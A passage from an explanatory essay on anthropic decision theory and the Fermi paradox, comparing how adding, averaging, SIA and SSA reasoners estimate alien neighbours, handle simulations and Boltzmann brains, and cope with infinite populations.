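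The two agents would differ if each coupon instead paid £1 to every person who ever lives. Average welfare would rise by £1 whatever the population, so the averaging agent would have no preference between X and Y. The believer would still choose Y, because she thinks it more likely. A believer who also averaged welfare would count the size of the population twice, once in her credence and once in her values, so in the original choice she would value the coupon on Y at 50.5 times the coupon on X.

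### Estimating whether there are neighbours

The question of whether aliens exist raises the same issue, because a universe where civilizations arise easily contains more agents like us. Suppose two possible universes are equally likely. One contains a single civilization like ours, and the other contains 100, all with neighbours. Each civilization estimates the probability that it has neighbours, and all their estimates are linked.

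If they add their scores, the crowded universe gets 100 times the weight of the empty one, so the best estimate is 100/101. If they average over the linked civilizations, the best estimate is 1/2. With squared-error penalties, saying 100/101 gives an expected total penalty of about 0.50, compared with 12.6 for 1/2. But the expected average penalty is 0.49 for 100/101 and 0.25 for 1/2.

We have also looked at the sky and found nobody. Suppose that a civilization in the crowded universe has a one in ten chance of finding no sign of its neighbours so far. About ten of the 100 would then see an empty sky. The best estimates become:

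| How the civilizations combine their scores | Before looking | After seeing an empty sky |
|---|---|---|
| Add them | 100/101 | 10/11 |
| Average over all civilizations like ours | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| Average over those that see an empty sky | 1/2 | Almost exactly 1/2 |

The empty sky leads both the adder and the wide averager to reduce the odds of neighbours by a factor of ten. They disagree only because they started with different odds. The narrow averager learns almost nothing, because in the crowded universe *somebody* was nearly certain to see an empty sky. FNC has the same problem in a large multiverse, and this is a serious fault in a method for estimating alien life.

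### Boltzmann brains and simulations

A large universe may also contain agents who share our thoughts but not our surroundings, such as Boltzmann brains, which form by chance with false memories and usually last only a moment. In *Anthropics and Fermi*, Armstrong leaves these brains out of the calculation. Each agent's score depends on whether there are aliens in her galaxy, and a Boltzmann brain isn't in the galaxy it believes it inhabits, so there is no sensible way to score it.

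A commenter objects that some Boltzmann brains might suspect what they are, in which case their beliefs wouldn't be entirely wrong. Armstrong's reason for ignoring these brains also depends on how he words the question. If he asked whether the *universe* is large, a Boltzmann brain could give a right or wrong answer like anyone else. An agent choosing an act rather than an estimate has a simpler reason to ignore them, since they don't survive long enough to do anything.

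Simulated people are harder to leave out, because they might discover simulated aliens in their simulated galaxy. Armstrong doubts that "simulation" has a clear general definition. He says that where it does, an agent may include or exclude simulated people, and both estimates make sense.

Including simulations can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose that each real civilization in the example runs nine simulations of a civilization like ours, each with nobody else in its galaxy. In the crowded universe, 100 real civilizations have neighbours and 900 simulated ones don't. In the empty universe, the one real civilization and its nine simulations all lack neighbours. Before anyone looks at the sky, an adder who includes the simulations gives neighbours a probability of 100/1,010, or about 0.10, while one who excludes them gives 0.99. The first is the probability that the adder will find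 anyone else in the galaxy, and the second is that probability if the galaxy is real.

### Models of spreading civilizations

Lukas Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019) replaces these invented numbers with estimates from astronomy. The prior for how often life arises on a suitable planet covers dozens of orders of magnitude. Finnveden first nearly rules out the highest rates, because no aliens have reached our galaxy. He then weights each remaining rate by the number of copies of us it would produce, so very low rates matter little. This leaves a fairly narrow range of rates, in which civilizations are about as common as they can be before one would probably have reached us.

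Finnveden then simulates how civilizations would spread if their probes travelled at 80% of the speed of light. On average, civilizations from Earth would reach about 5% of the accessible universe before anyone else. If they never left Earth, other civilizations would eventually take 64% of that 5%, and the remaining 36% would stay empty. When he varies his assumptions, the 64% figure ranges from roughly 50% to 80%.

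An SIA reasoner can read these numbers as ordinary expectations. An agent who follows ADT and adds up welfare reads them as weights for her decisions, because her choice takes effect wherever she has a copy. Either way, the numbers imply that if aliens would make as good use of the space as our descendants would, preventing human extinction is worth only 36% as much as it would be if what aliens do had no value.

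A commenter on Finnveden's post points out that SIA and ADT can still favour different theories. On one theory, only Earth has life, and it is certain to have it. On another, every planet has a 50% chance of life. Leaving aside how plausible each theory is to begin with, an SIA reasoner who knows she is on Earth favours the first by 2 to 1. But an agent who follows ADT and adds up welfare also counts aliens who reason as she does. With 1,000 planets, about 500 would be inhabited on the second theory, so she favours that theory by about 500 to 1 if everyone on them is linked to her. If none of the aliens are linked to her, she agrees with the SIA reasoner.

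Tristan Cook's model, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, also covers agents who average. A "grabby" civilization, in a term from Robin Hanson and colleagues, expands at a large fraction of the speed of light and visibly changes the space it occupies. Cook starts from three priors about how hard it is for intelligent life to evolve. He then takes into account when humanity appeared, how long Earth stays habitable, and the absence of any grabby civilization in view. The probability or decision weight for our being alone in the observable universe comes out as follows:

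| How easily life evolves, on the prior | SIA | ADT, adding | ADT, averaging | SSA, without grabby observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily | Below 0.1% | 0.2% | 70% | 64% |
| In between | Below 0.1% | 0.2% | 89% | 85% |
| With difficulty | Below 0.1% | 0.2% | 94% | 92% |

Changing the prior makes much less difference than switching from adding to averaging. The averager acts as if we are alone because, if we were, our descendants would be a large part of everyone who ever lives, so her choices could change the average.

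The averager's result is less secure than it looks in the table. If she were certain that planets around stars that live much longer than the Sun can support advanced life, she would act as if there were grabby civilizations within our reach.

Cook calls the ADT figures wagers, and two of his variations show why. If grabby civilizations are likely to fight over everything they can reach, an adder has less to gain in a crowded universe, and with a high enough chance of war she acts as if there are no other civilizations. If civilizations are likely to trade on very good terms, an averager acts as if there are many others. The prospect of war or trade is not evidence of whether aliens exist, so an agent who wanted only a good score for her estimate would ignore it. An agent's estimate can therefore differ from her wager even if she adds in both cases.

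The same difference removes a second doomsday argument, one based on SIA. If few civilizations ever expand, life can be common without filling the sky, so more people see what we see. SIA therefore favours a low chance that a civilization like ours will expand. If the chance is equally likely to be 1/10 or 1/1,000, SIA can favour the lower figure by up to 100 to 1. But an adder who cares mainly about the far future counts only the copies whose civilizations go on to expand, and their share of all her copies is 100 times as large if the chance is 1/10 as it is if the chance is 1/1,000. The two factors cancel, so she acts on her original even odds. For an adder who cares only about people alive today, the second factor doesn't apply, so she acts as if expansion is unlikely.

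Hanson's group used grabby aliens to explain why humanity appeared so early. Small stars last for trillions of years, so most of the time in which life could evolve is still to come. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, nobody can evolve later, and we are no longer unusually early. Cook uses the same reference class, the one in the table's last column, but doesn't reproduce their result. He finds that our early arrival is instead evidence against life around long-lived stars. Without such life, our arrival would also be less unusual.

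Armstrong objects to the explanation itself because SIA gives no extra support to nearby grabby aliens, which don't increase the number of people in our position. Hanson replies that we should look for theories on which our position is less surprising, which would favour SSA over SIA. Armstrong treats SSA and SIA as different questions, and answers that a question isn't more likely to be correct because its answer is less surprising. By Hanson's standard, the best reference class would contain only 21st-century humans, since it is no surprise that they live in the 21st century.

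### Infinitely many copies

All these calculations assume a finite number of observers, but current measurements suggest that space is flat or nearly flat, and it may be infinite. Cook cites an estimate by the physicist Max Tegmark that a person's nearest exact copy is about 10 to the power of 10²⁹ metres away. Cook avoids infinite numbers of observers by modelling a very large finite region. Finnveden applies the finite advice to infinite universes and hopes that philosophers will eventually justify doing so.

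SIA fails if the *expected* number of observers is infinite, even if every possible world is finite. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance of two observers, a 1/4 chance of four, a 1/8 chance of eight, and so on. Under SIA, each world's weight is its probability times its population, which in this example is always 1. Infinitely many equal weights can't be turned into probabilities that add up to 1. SSA fails when a single world contains infinitely many observers, because one of them can't be picked at random with equal chances.

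Armstrong says that ADT works with infinitely many agents just as it does with finitely many, if the agents have bounded utilities or finitely many options. The second condition seems too weak for an agent who adds up her copies' gains and losses. Suppose she can buy a coupon that pays £1 on tails, and there are infinitely many copies of her whichever way the coin falls. She has only two options, but if the copies buy at any price between zero and £1, they gain an infinite amount on tails and lose an infinite amount on heads, so the expected value is undefined.

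Bounded utility gives her an answer, but not always a useful one. Suppose the best possible outcome is worth 1 to her and the worst −1, and that infinite gains and losses reach these limits. Buying is then worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, whether the coupon costs 10 pence or 90. She is indifferent at both prices, although 10 pence is plainly the better deal.

Linked estimates have the same problem. If heads produces one agent and tails infinitely many, an agent who adds the copies' penalties must say that tails is certain, because any lower probability gives an infinite total penalty on tails. If both results produce infinitely many agents, every number gives an infinite expected penalty, so adding cannot rank them. An agent who averages over exact copies still says 1/2. The copies all give the same number and receive the same penalty, so that penalty can serve as the average however many copies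 there are.
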